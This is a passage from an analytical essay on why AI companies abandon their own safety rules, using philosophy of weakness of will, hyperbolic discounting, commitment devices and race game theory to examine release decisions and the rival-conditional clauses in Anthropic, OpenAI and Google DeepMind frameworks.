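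Refusing to blame companies would also leave almost nobody to answer for serious harm in the cases Thompson described, where each individual's mistake was small. Partly for this reason, many legal systems hold corporations liable in civil law, and some also in criminal law. List and Pettit add that blaming a group can push its members to give up harmful practices. They set three demanding conditions for blame: the matter must be grave, the group must have known what it was doing, and it must have been in control of it. According to the encyclopedia's entry, some groups meet the first two, but List and Pettit have not explained how a group could have the required control.

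None of this helps if outsiders never learn who decided what. The shield works in practice because a company can announce that "we" judged the risk acceptable, and outsiders can't tell whether the officers were unanimous or mostly opposed the release. The company could weaken the shield by recording how each officer voted on each condition and showing the record to an outside reviewer. After a bad release in the example above, the reviewer could hold the company responsible for its voting rule, ask A and C why they had thought the risk acceptable, and find out who decided that the officers should never vote on the release itself.

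## Weakness of will and the case for sticking to a rule

A company can reach a clear and consistent decision to hold back a dangerous model and then release it anyway. When a person does something like this, philosophers call it weakness of will, and they have argued since Plato about what that is. The answer matters for safety policies because the people in charge might launch while knowing they should wait, or they might have come to believe by launch week that waiting is a mistake.

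### Acting against one's judgement

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone knowingly chooses the worse option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes how Donald Davidson tried to show in 1970 that people can. By his definition, someone acts weakly if they intentionally do one thing while believing they could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. A chief executive who signs a release while thinking that the company should wait, all things considered, acts weakly in this sense.

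Davidson also thought that people most want what they judge to be better, and do what they most want, which seems to make weakness impossible. To solve this, he distinguished weighing the reasons from drawing a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to Hercule Poirot, who can see that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is the murderer. Similarly, weak-willed people see that their reasons favor one action without concluding that it is better. They don't contradict themselves, but they are irrational, because they break what Davidson called the principle of continence, which is to do what you judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

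Michael Bratman objected to Davidson's view with the example of Sam, who has drunk much of a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam says that it would be best to stop but that he is drinking anyway. He seems to have concluded that stopping would be best, but Davidson has to deny that he has.

### Giving up a resolution

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Richard Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. By a resolution, he means an intention that someone forms partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. Two people might both be convinced that they should give up meat but keep eating it. One has never intended to stop, while the other has vowed to stop many times and always gives in. Both act against their judgement, but Holton thinks that only the one who keeps breaking vows is weak-willed.

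Holton later accepted that he had gone too far in claiming that this is all people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will". For a safety policy, though, which failure is more likely matters more than which one counts as weakness of will, and the one Holton describes seems more likely. He points out that temptation often corrupts judgement, so that people do what they think best at the time but would not have thought best when calmer.

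Suppose a company's executives resolve in January not to release any model until its filter has passed a certain test. In June they have a finished model, a filter that narrowly fails and customers waiting. By launch week they sincerely believe that the test is too strict. If they launch, they are following their own judgement, so they aren't weak-willed by Davidson's definition. They might still be by Holton's, which depends on whether they had good reason to abandon their resolution.

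A person can abandon a resolution without being weak-willed. Someone who has resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, should drink if the thirst becomes terrible. Holton also makes an exception for people who become convinced, even unreasonably, that their resolution rested on a false premise, unless the new belief is a rationalisation brought on by the desires they had resolved to resist. The executives' belief about the test could be such a rationalisation, and they may not know whether it is.

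Alison McIntyre points out that if acting against one's judgement is the worst kind of irrationality, people who break a resolution can escape that charge by persuading themselves that the resolution was wrong. She thinks this usually makes things worse, and that staying clear-headed while giving in can be "a modest accomplishment" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). This seems right for companies too. A company that launches too early and records a breach still has its rule for the next model, but if it rewrites the rule first, it records no breach and holds the next model to a lower standard.

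### Why a preference can reverse before a launch

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has an explanation for why judgement shifts at such a predictable time. Economists usually assume that people discount future rewards exponentially, which means that a reward loses the same proportion of its value for each extra week of delay. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, describes the evidence he collected against this from experiments on animals and people, clinical observation and brain anatomy. He argues that the real curve is hyperbolic, so value rises steeply as a reward gets close. In its simplest form,

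value = A / (1 + kD)

where A is what the reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay until then, and k sets how steeply the person discounts.

Suppose a company can launch a model on an early date, for a payoff of 50, or finish the safeguards and launch four weeks later, for a payoff of 100. If it discounts hyperbolically at a rate k of 1 per week, it divides each payoff by one plus the number of weeks until the launch. When the early date is t weeks away, launching early is therefore worth 50 / (1 + t) and waiting is worth 100 / (5 + t). The two are equal when 50(5 + t) = 100(1 + t), so t = 3. The company prefers the later launch while the early date is more than three weeks away, but prefers to launch early once that date is less than three weeks away.

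Exponential discounting produces no such reversal. If a reward keeps a fraction d of its value for each week of delay, waiting is worth 100 × d^(t+4) and launching early is worth 50 × d^t. The ratio of the two is 2 × d^4, which doesn't depend on t. A company that discounts by 10% a week (d = 0.9) gets a ratio of about 1.3 and prefers to wait at every date. One that discounts by 20% a week gets about 0.8 and always prefers the early launch, so it would never have resolved to wait.

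| Weeks before the early date | Early launch, hyperbolic | Waiting, hyperbolic | Early launch, exponential (10% a week) | Waiting, exponential (10% a week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 36.5 | 47.8 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 45.0 | 59.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 65.6 |

Applying this model to a company is only an analogy. Ainslie's evidence comes from people and animals, and the numbers here are invented. A k of 1 per week is very steep, since it makes a reward a week away worth half as much as the same reward today. Companies have finance departments that deliberately discount exponentially, but they also have managers whose bonuses depend on this quarter's revenue, which could produce a similar reversal even if nobody discounts hyperbolically. A company can also have a good reason to change its mind three weeks before a launch, such as learning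 that the unfinished safeguard doesn't work and never will. The model explains how somebody could sincerely plan to wait and later sincerely want not to, but a company may change its mind for other reasons.

### Ropes, precedents and delays

If a company can predict that its preference will reverse, it can prepare. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made Homer's hero the standard example of self-binding. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When he begs them to let him go, they tie him tighter. The method works even if his judgement fails completely, because it no longer affects the ship's course. The drawback is that the crew would also ignore him if he tried to warn them of a rock ahead.

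Elster had once treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves like this, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he became much more doubtful. The people who write a constitution are often trying to bind others, such as their political opponents or later generations, rather than themselves. A society also has nobody outside it, apart from international bodies, to enforce its commitments, so it can usually undo them if it wants to.

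Elster's doubt about whether a group binds itself or some members bind others also applies to companies. Safety staff who draft a strict release rule may be less worried about their own future temptations than about the sales department's. That can be a good reason to write the rule, but the sales staff never made the resolution, so they have less reason to feel bound by it and more reason to look for a way around it. Elster's doubt about outside enforcement applies less, because a company can make a contract with an outsider and a court can enforce it. However, the company has to choose to do so, and if its own board can amend the policy, the company can still release itself.

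Ainslie describes a way to resist temptation without external constraint. If a person sees today's choice as a test case for similar choices later, they have more incentive to hold out, because the later rewards of the whole series are at stake. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best over time by cooperating, though each is tempted to cheat. Here, the other player is the person's own future self. The lines people draw between cooperating and cheating become what he calls personal rules.

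In the launch example, with two weeks to go, launching early is worth 16.7 and waiting is worth 14.3, so the company would launch early. Now suppose it expects two more launches of the same kind, ten and twenty weeks later, and believes it will treat all three alike. Launching early each time is worth 22.7 in total and waiting each time is worth 23.9, so the company waits. This helps much less on the early date itself, when the company would need more than 600 further launches in the series before waiting came out ahead. With discounting this steep, people have to think about precedent before the temptation is strongest.

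Treating a choice as a precedent also depends on two beliefs. In Holton's example, a smoker has to believe that refusing this cigarette will lead to quitting for good, and that accepting it means never quitting. Holton thinks the second belief is hard to justify, because many people quit only after several failed attempts. A person can also decide that today's case is special and so sets no precedent. Executives could easily decide this about a release, since no two frontier models are alike.

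Simple wording leaves less room for rationalisation. In a 2015 lecture, Holton discussed the sentence "We don't torture". George W. Bush used it as a statement of fact, which was false, while Barack Obama used it as a statement of resolve. Holton is interested in how moral resolutions overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces. "We don't release a model whose filter has failed" would be a resolution of that kind. "We release models only when the risk is acceptable" would not help much, because an executive who is tempted to release a model will judge the risk acceptable.

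The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a planner can get a bad result even without being tempted. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. Everyone knows that once houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So people build, and the government pays to protect their houses. Its preferences never changed and it chose sensibly at each step, but it ended up with houses on the flood plain and a bill for the defences. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan today includes a step that will not be the best choice when the time comes.

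An AI company could end up in the same position with its own engineers. Karnofsky argues for safety policies partly on the grounds that people build a safeguard in time if the launch depends on it. But if engineers expect managers to launch with an unfinished safeguard rather than delay a finished model, the engineers will work on something else, and the managers will then face that choice. The rule gets the safeguard built only if the engineers believe the company will follow the rule.

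Kydland and Prescott recommended making policy rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, and suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. A much shorter delay would be enough in the launch example. If the company had to announce any loosening of its rule more than three weeks before using it, it would have to decide while it still preferred to wait. This works only if the company can't waive the notice period as easily as it can change the rule, and the notice period would also delay justified changes.

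### Keeping a plan after the benefit has arrived

So far, the person has had a good reason to keep the plan, even if they have temporarily lost sight of it. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), that reason is missing. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. If you pass, you will have the money before it is time to drink, and you keep it whether or not you drink.

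You can hardly intend to drink the toxin tomorrow if you know that you will have no reason to drink it then. This is a problem for the obvious plan, which is to form the intention, collect the money and pour the toxin away. It seems that a rational person cannot win the money, while someone stubborn enough to drink for no reason can.

Safety policies resemble the toxin puzzle. A company that promises to pause if its models become dangerous can immediately gain regulators' trust and attract researchers. By the time a pause is due, it already has much of this benefit. Unlike drinking the toxin, pausing would still do some good, and the company will need people to trust it again. But insofar as it made the promise for the immediate benefits, those benefits give it no further reason to pause.

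David Gauthier argued that it is rational to drink the toxin. He compared the whole course of action with never having adopted it, reasoning that a person with a million dollars and a day of illness is better off than a person with neither. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended a related idea called resolute choice. A myopic chooser makes a plan without foreseeing that they will abandon it. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and either picks a less ambitious plan or gives something up to bind themselves, as Ulysses does. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out without that sacrifice. If companies could choose resolutely, they would not need outside enforcers, although outsiders would still need a way to tell which companies were resolute.

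Bratman thinks Gauthier and McClennen go too far. A person who already has the money would gain nothing by drinking the toxin, even if they had planned to. He proposes a no-regret condition, under which it is reasonable to stick to a plan despite temptation if you would afterward be glad you had and would regret having given in. Someone who resists a third glass of wine before an early start will be glad the next morning. Someone who pours away the toxin won't regret it, so the condition doesn't support drinking it.

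In the launch example, Bratman's condition supports waiting, because once both dates have passed the company will clearly prefer 100 to 50. The condition gives much less support when the danger is a rare catastrophe. If an unfinished safeguard leads to disaster in one launch out of a hundred, nothing will have gone wrong in the other 99. The company might still regret taking the risk, but people seldom regret risks that turned out well, particularly when others would have suffered most of the harm. A company that relied on anticipated regret would probably launch too often.

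### Keeping the question closed

Holton distinguishes whether it is rational to reconsider a resolution from whether it is rational to revise it after reconsidering, which the other philosophers tend to treat as one question. He agrees with Bratman that anybody who reconsiders drinking the toxin should decide not to. But he thinks a resolution gives people a reason not to reconsider if what prompts them is the desire they resolved to resist. This also helps with the old bootstrapping objection, that people can't create a reason to do something merely by intending to do it. On his view, a resolution is mainly a reason not to reconsider, and once someone does reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many.

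Holton compares suspending a resolution to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate. You may only have wanted to feel the force of the water, but you can no longer hold it back. You can, however, inspect the bolts without removing them. Holton calls the equivalent for resolutions "rehearsal", which means reminding yourself of the resolution and perhaps of your reasons for it. A release meeting could work the same way. The executives would check whether the filter had passed its test, but they would discuss whether it needs to pass at a separate meeting, on a date that didn't depend on any launch.

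Part of the evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to come back and get two. Children who could see either reward were far worse at waiting, though Mischel had expected the sight to help them. The most successful children sang, covered their eyes or, in one case, took a nap. Companies releasing frontier models are very different from children waiting for cookies, but a company could easily remove a similar temptation by keeping revenue forecasts out of the meeting where it judges a safeguard.

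Holton also argues that willpower tires with use, like a muscle. He relied on experiments in which people who had resisted chocolates gave up sooner on a puzzle, but warned that this research was too recent to be secure. Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) later tested for the tiring effect in more than 2,000 people at 23 laboratories and found almost none. This weakens Holton's account of how people resist temptation, but not his argument that they do better if they avoid reconsidering a decision.

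### The charge of rule-worship

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), J. J. C. Smart argued that obeying a generally beneficial rule when we know that breaking it would have better results is superstitious "rule-worship". In one of his examples, a man dying on a desert island with his gold makes his companion promise to give it to a jockey club. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it can't damage anyone's trust in promises. Smart thought the survivor should give the gold to a hospital that needs an X-ray machine.

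If he is right, a safety policy should never stop a launch that would do more good than harm. A company might have a model that could speed up medical research but whose filter fails its test only on some obscure category of question. If the rule delayed that model for six weeks, people could die as a result.

But Smart described people who have "perfect faith in the impartiality of our calculations". Executives in launch week are not justified in having that faith, even if they are honest and usually correct. Suppose they believe an exception to the rule is justified on twenty occasions, and they are right on seventeen. Each justified exception benefits the company and the public by 1 unit, and each mistaken one harms them by 10. Making all twenty exceptions gains 17 units and loses 30, so following the rule every time would have been better. With those stakes, the executives would have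 to be right more than about 91% of the time for their exceptions to do more good than harm.

Smart could accept this. He granted that people may do better by following a habit than by calculating, if their own interests would bias the calculation, but he treated such rules only as rules of thumb. His objection still applies when somebody actually knows that their case is one of the seventeen, but the executives feel equally sure about all twenty. One solution is to let them make an exception only if they can persuade somebody who gains nothing from the launch. Adding "unless breaking the rule would do more good" to the rule would not help, because it would hand the decision back to the people whose judgement is in doubt.

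Another common reply to Smart is that other people rely on rules, so a breach does damage beyond the case at hand. But as the desert island case shows, a breach that nobody discovers does no such damage. This is a problem for AI companies, which train and test their models in private.

### When the weakness belongs to the group

This theory began with individuals, and Pettit's *Akrasia, collective and individual* extends it to groups. Akrasia is the Greek word for lack of self-control. In Pettit's sense, an agent is akratic if it fails to respond as its own beliefs, judgements or intentions require, even though the conditions for responding are normal. He thinks a group can be akratic if it forms its judgements as a unit and keeps them consistent, as a well-run company does. A crowd can't be, because it has no judgements of its own to violate. Pettit describes akrasia as a constitutional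 disorder, meaning that the group fails to achieve the unity it claims when it presents itself as an agent.

The discursive dilemma can easily lead a company to act against its own judgement. Suppose a policy requires a delay if a model has crossed a threshold and its safeguards are unfinished. Officer A thinks that both conditions are met, B only the first and C only the second. If they vote on each condition, the company concludes that it must delay, but B and C personally think that it should launch. If they use their majority to launch anyway, the company acts against its judgement even though every officer has acted on their own. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* holds that individuals always decide for themselves whether to act in the group's name or their own. To keep its commitment, the company therefore needs B and C to carry out a decision that they think is wrong.

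B and C could instead ask the company to revise its earlier findings. Pettit accepts that a group may do this occasionally, but he argues that this can't be its standard response. If a group drops a past commitment whenever it conflicts with what the majority now wants, nobody, including its own members, can take the group seriously as an agent pursuing a purpose.

Hernandez Flowerman (2024), in *Weakness of Political Will*, objects that Pettit and List look only at conflicts between a group and its members, when a group's will can also break down internally. She identifies four such breakdowns, using American climate policy as her main example:

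- *Failure of commitment*: the group never commits itself to pursuing its own aims, perhaps because its factions are deadlocked.
- *Failure of rationality*: it misjudges its situation or its options.
- *True akrasia*: it judges that it ought to do something and decides not to.
- *Failure to follow through*: it makes the right decision and doesn't carry it out.

Misjudging the options is probably the hardest of these for a company to notice in itself. Hernandez Flowerman borrows Elster's idea of adaptive preferences, in which people unconsciously downgrade what they believe they can't have. Managers who have decided that no company can realistically pause might come to believe that a pause would not have made anyone safer, and then see no conflict between their aims and their actions. In true akrasia, by contrast, the company's own records would contain both a judgement that it should delay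 and a decision to launch.

### Learning, temptation and new management

A company may loosen a safety rule for several reasons, only some of which involve weakness of will: it has learned something, its members' preferences shifted as a launch approached, or different people now hold power.

| Cause of the change | Is it weakness of will? | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| The company learned something | No | A finding that bears on the purpose of the rule and would persuade people with no stake in the launch |
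| Preferences shifted near a launch | Yes, if the shift was unreasonable and the rule existed to resist it | Old arguments that suddenly seem stronger, and a model waiting for release |
| Different people hold power | Not for the newcomers; possibly for the company | Supporters of the rule who have left or lost a vote without changing their minds |

New management is the hardest case. A new chief executive who never believed in the rule isn't weak for dropping it, because they never resolved to resist anything. But if the company is an agent that outlasts its managers, the company did make that resolution. If it still claims the same aims and the new managers have found the delay too expensive, it is giving in to the pressure it resolved to withstand. If its owners have openly given it different aims, the change is more like a conversion and isn't weakness, though it could be worse for everyone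 else.

Timing helps somewhat to tell the causes apart. A dated memo that criticised the test months before any model failed it is good evidence of learning, while a criticism that first appeared after the failure is much weaker evidence. The later criticism is still some evidence, because people also examine a test most closely after a model fails it. The company could have reviewers judge the criticism without knowing which model is awaiting release or whether it passed.

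The direction of the changes also helps show whether a company is revising its rules because of what it has learned. A company that expects to find its rule too strict already has a reason to loosen it, so what it learns later should sometimes favor stricter rules and sometimes looser ones. If nearly all its revisions loosen the rules, something besides learning is probably influencing them. Zhu classes 230 of 306 changes across the industry as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment. However, moving a commitment to another document need not weaken it, and companies that knew little in 2023 may have deliberately started with strict rules, planning to relax them as they learned more.

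A record of who voted for what would help distinguish a shift in preferences from a change of power. If the officers who adopted the rule now vote to drop it, they have changed their minds, for good reasons or bad. If they still support it but newcomers have outvoted them, power has changed hands. Several causes can also operate at once, and Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026 could in principle have involved all three.

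Companies could make this much easier to judge by writing down, when they adopt a rule, which findings would justify loosening it. If the executives with the failing filter had written in January that they would drop the test if it blocked harmless questions as often as dangerous ones, and the June data showed that it did, outsiders would have good reason to believe them. Pointing only to the waiting customers would be less convincing, because the executives already knew in January that customers would be waiting.

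## Whether a rule can hold when rivals do not follow it

A company can drop a safety rule because its rivals ignore it without being weak-willed in Holton's sense. Its executives might consider the question calmly, with no launch due for months, and conclude that a rule only their company follows will only help a less careful company win. Even McClennen's resolute chooser may find that a plan was best only if others cooperated.

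Competition also calls for a different remedy, because a rival that sees a company bind itself to a rule can take advantage of it. Ulysses did not face this risk when he had himself tied to the mast, since the Sirens would sing the same song either way.

Competitive pressure is easy to confuse with the temptation to launch, because executives who want to launch can usually point to a rival. One check is whether the company would accept the rule if it also bound its rivals, since a company that still wouldn't is using competition as an excuse.

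### Two companies and a launch

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a new model with unfinished safeguards. Each can launch now or wait until the safeguards are ready. The numbers below are what each outcome is worth to each company.

| | Birch holds | Birch launches |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds | 3 each | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
| Alder launches | Alder 4, Birch 0 | 1 each |

If Birch holds, Alder gets 4 by launching and 3 by holding. If Birch launches, Alder gets 1 by launching and 0 by holding. Alder therefore does better by launching, whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. They both launch and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if neither company's preferences ever change.

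Now suppose Alder promises to hold no matter what, and Birch believes it. Birch gets 3 if it holds and 4 if it launches, so it launches, and Alder gets nothing. Making Alder's promise more believable only makes it safer for Birch to exploit.

Alder does better with a conditional commitment, a promise to hold only if Birch holds. If Birch believes this, it expects Alder to match its choice. Birch then expects 3 for holding and 1 for launching, so holding is its best choice.

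Alder has to notice a launch by Birch before it can answer. Suppose Alder detects and answers the launch with probability p, leaving Birch with 1, and that Birch otherwise gets 4. Launching is then worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, to Birch. Holding is worth 3, so it is at least as good for Birch when p ≥ 1/3, which means Alder needs to catch only one launch in three.

That figure is encouragingly low, but it depends on several assumptions. One is that Alder can answer in time to take away most of what Birch gained. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models racing AI companies whose internal progress becomes visible only after a lag. If a head start left Birch with 2.5 even after Alder's answer, p would have to be at least 2/3. If it left Birch with more than 3, even certain detection would not be enough.

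Alder could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that Birch has launched when it hasn't. Alder would then launch, and Birch would get 0 despite having held. If the probability of this mistake is q, holding is worth only 3(1 − q) to Birch. The condition becomes p − q ≥ 1/3, so any increase in q raises the minimum detection probability p by the same amount.

Customers could punish Birch instead of Alder doing so. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a team that ignores safety gets nothing if outsiders find out, because nobody adopts its product. If Birch faced the same loss, a slightly lower chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

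| Change to the game | Lowest chance of detection that makes holding best for Birch |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Launching alone is worth 10 instead of 4 | 78% |
| Birch still gets 2.5 if Alder answers | 67% |
| Alder wrongly answers one time in five | 53% |
| Customers abandon Birch if they find out | 25% |

Birch must also believe both parts of Alder's promise. The threat to launch if Birch launches is credible, since Alder would rather get 1 than 0. The promise to hold if Birch holds is harder to believe, because Alder could get 4 by breaking it. If each company promises to hold only if the other does, they can keep their promises by both holding or by both launching, so one of them has to go first or they have to agree on a date.

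A third company may be able to ruin the arrangement by launching regardless, because Alder and Birch can hold back only for as long as their lead over it lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

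The payoffs might be wrong. If Alder's managers were so worried about an accident that launching alone was worth only 2 to them, they would prefer to hold as long as Birch did. They would still launch if Birch launched, but to hold they would need only assurance that Birch will too. A company that sincerely offers to slow down if everyone else does is saying it has these preferences. Some evidence suggests people respond to each other this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done. They also tended to choose the unsafe option more often when behind, which is a bad sign for any arrangement that depends on the second-place company holding.

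### A race with one winner

Companies can also cut safety a little at a time to gain a little speed. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

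A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut adds x to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, or s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives

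s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the result is above 1. Safety therefore falls as teams join the race or grow more hostile. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 60% to 20%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, suggests that enmity might be low because coming first may not be much of an advantage, or because a disaster might threaten the wider economy that every firm depends on.

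Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team without this knowledge can't tell whether cutting safety would change who wins. If every team's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is, and it can take precautions only in proportion to that lead. When the top two teams are nearly level, the winner takes almost no precautions.

There are exceptions. If skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

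The result about knowledge is compatible with the game between Alder and Birch, in which better detection made holding easier, because the two involve different kinds of knowledge. Alder needs to know what Birch is doing, whereas the dangerous knowledge in the race model is how capable a rival is. The teams in that model also can't make conditional promises, so they can't use what they know to restrain each other. Ideally, companies could check each other's safeguards without learning how close anyone was to the next breakthrough. In reality, benchmarks quickly show how capable a released model is, while much of what protects it stays private.

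Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out differences in enmity, uncertain information and gradual reactions. A bigger limitation here is that their model covers a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. AI companies release new models every few months, the lead changes, and the company in third place could cause a catastrophe too. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The model is more useful for identifying what makes skimping on safety attractive, above all a close race between teams that hate to lose.

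### What companies have written about rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, and one of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic replaced that promise partly with conditional ones. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

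- *Anthropic is in the lead.* It has such a model or will have one imminently, and it has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
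- *A competitor has found a better safeguard.* Anthropic could adopt it for about the same cost or less. It will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay.

This list omits the most worrying situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not committed to any delay there. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the list doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to its executives.

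The standard of evidence matters as much as the scenarios. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of them applies. Asking for strong evidence that all its competitors are careful protects it from being fooled, but it also means treating a rival that is careful but can't prove it as if it were careless, which in the game is a false alarm. If Alder failed more than two-thirds of the time to recognise that Birch was holding, holding would not be worthwhile for Birch even if Alder detected every launch. Anthropic hopes that rivals will respond by making their safety work easier to verify, and says it intends to do the same.

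OpenAI starts from the opposite default. Its April 2025 framework keeps its requirements in place unless another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, in which case OpenAI "may adjust" them. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out. OpenAI may drop the clause in the rewrite of the framework that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

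Google DeepMind uses the broadest wording. It wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations across the field adopt similar ones. It did not specify how many must do so, who judges this, or whether it would announce a change.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals' conduct can do | Trigger a duty to delay or improve | Permit looser requirements | Affect whether the protocols apply |
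| If it can't tell what rivals are doing | No duty to delay | Requirements stand | Unclear |
| Limit on loosening | Extra approval and disclosure if marginal risk is important | Safeguards must stay more protective | None stated |

I think OpenAI's clause is the best drafted of the three conditional commitments, because OpenAI keeps its rules by default and a rival can see what would change that. But OpenAI only threatens to loosen its rules, and does not commit to tightening them if everyone else does. Anthropic does offer something in return for a rival's restraint, which is harder to believe than a threat to loosen rules, and more valuable.

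### Why marginal risk can mislead everyone at once

According to the marginal risk argument, withholding a model achieves little if a terrorist can already get the same help from a competitor's model. Anthropic adds that a company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier, while the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen.

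The problem with this argument is that every company can make it. Suppose five companies offer equally helpful models, which together create a 10% chance of an attack each year. An attacker needs only one of the models, so if any one company withdraws its model, the chance stays at 10%. Each company can therefore truthfully put its marginal risk at zero. But these five assessments also add up to zero, so they leave out the entire 10% risk that would disappear if all five companies withdrew their models.

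The companies could also loosen their rules step by step. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival should prevent this if companies judge one another accurately. But suppose two companies start with equally strong safeguards, each underestimates the other's by 10%, and they take turns lowering their own to match their estimates. After six adjustments, the company that moved last has safeguards about 53% as strong as at the start (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), although neither intended to fall below the other.

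Anthropic's 2023 policy did not let it excuse its own risk by pointing to rival models, which kept it from contributing to this kind of slide. The current policy has weaker protections. Besides getting approval from the board and the trust, Anthropic must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to everyone else's, so in the example of the five companies it would at least have to acknowledge the 10%.

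Marginal risk is rarely zero for the leading company. If its rivals are three months behind, releasing a dangerous model brings the danger forward by three months. If the risk is 10% a year, those three months add about 2.5 percentage points. The argument that rivals would release a similar model anyway is therefore stronger for a follower than for the leader, although the leader usually has more money at stake and so more reason to make it.

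A related argument, from a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, is that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves fast but only a 60% chance if anyone else does. This is valid if the numbers are right, but executives at several companies could each believe that their own company is the 80% one, and they can't all be correct.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates take a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

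Suppose this pressure, from recruits or customers, took more than 1 off the value of launching with unfinished safeguards. Launching alone would then be worth less than 3 and launching alongside a rival less than 0, so each company would hold whatever the other did. That would be better than any conditional promise, because nobody would have to detect anything. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and recruits are probably better at spreading popular practices than at getting a rival to give up months of progress. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, which induces others to race too.

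### Anthropic slows down alone

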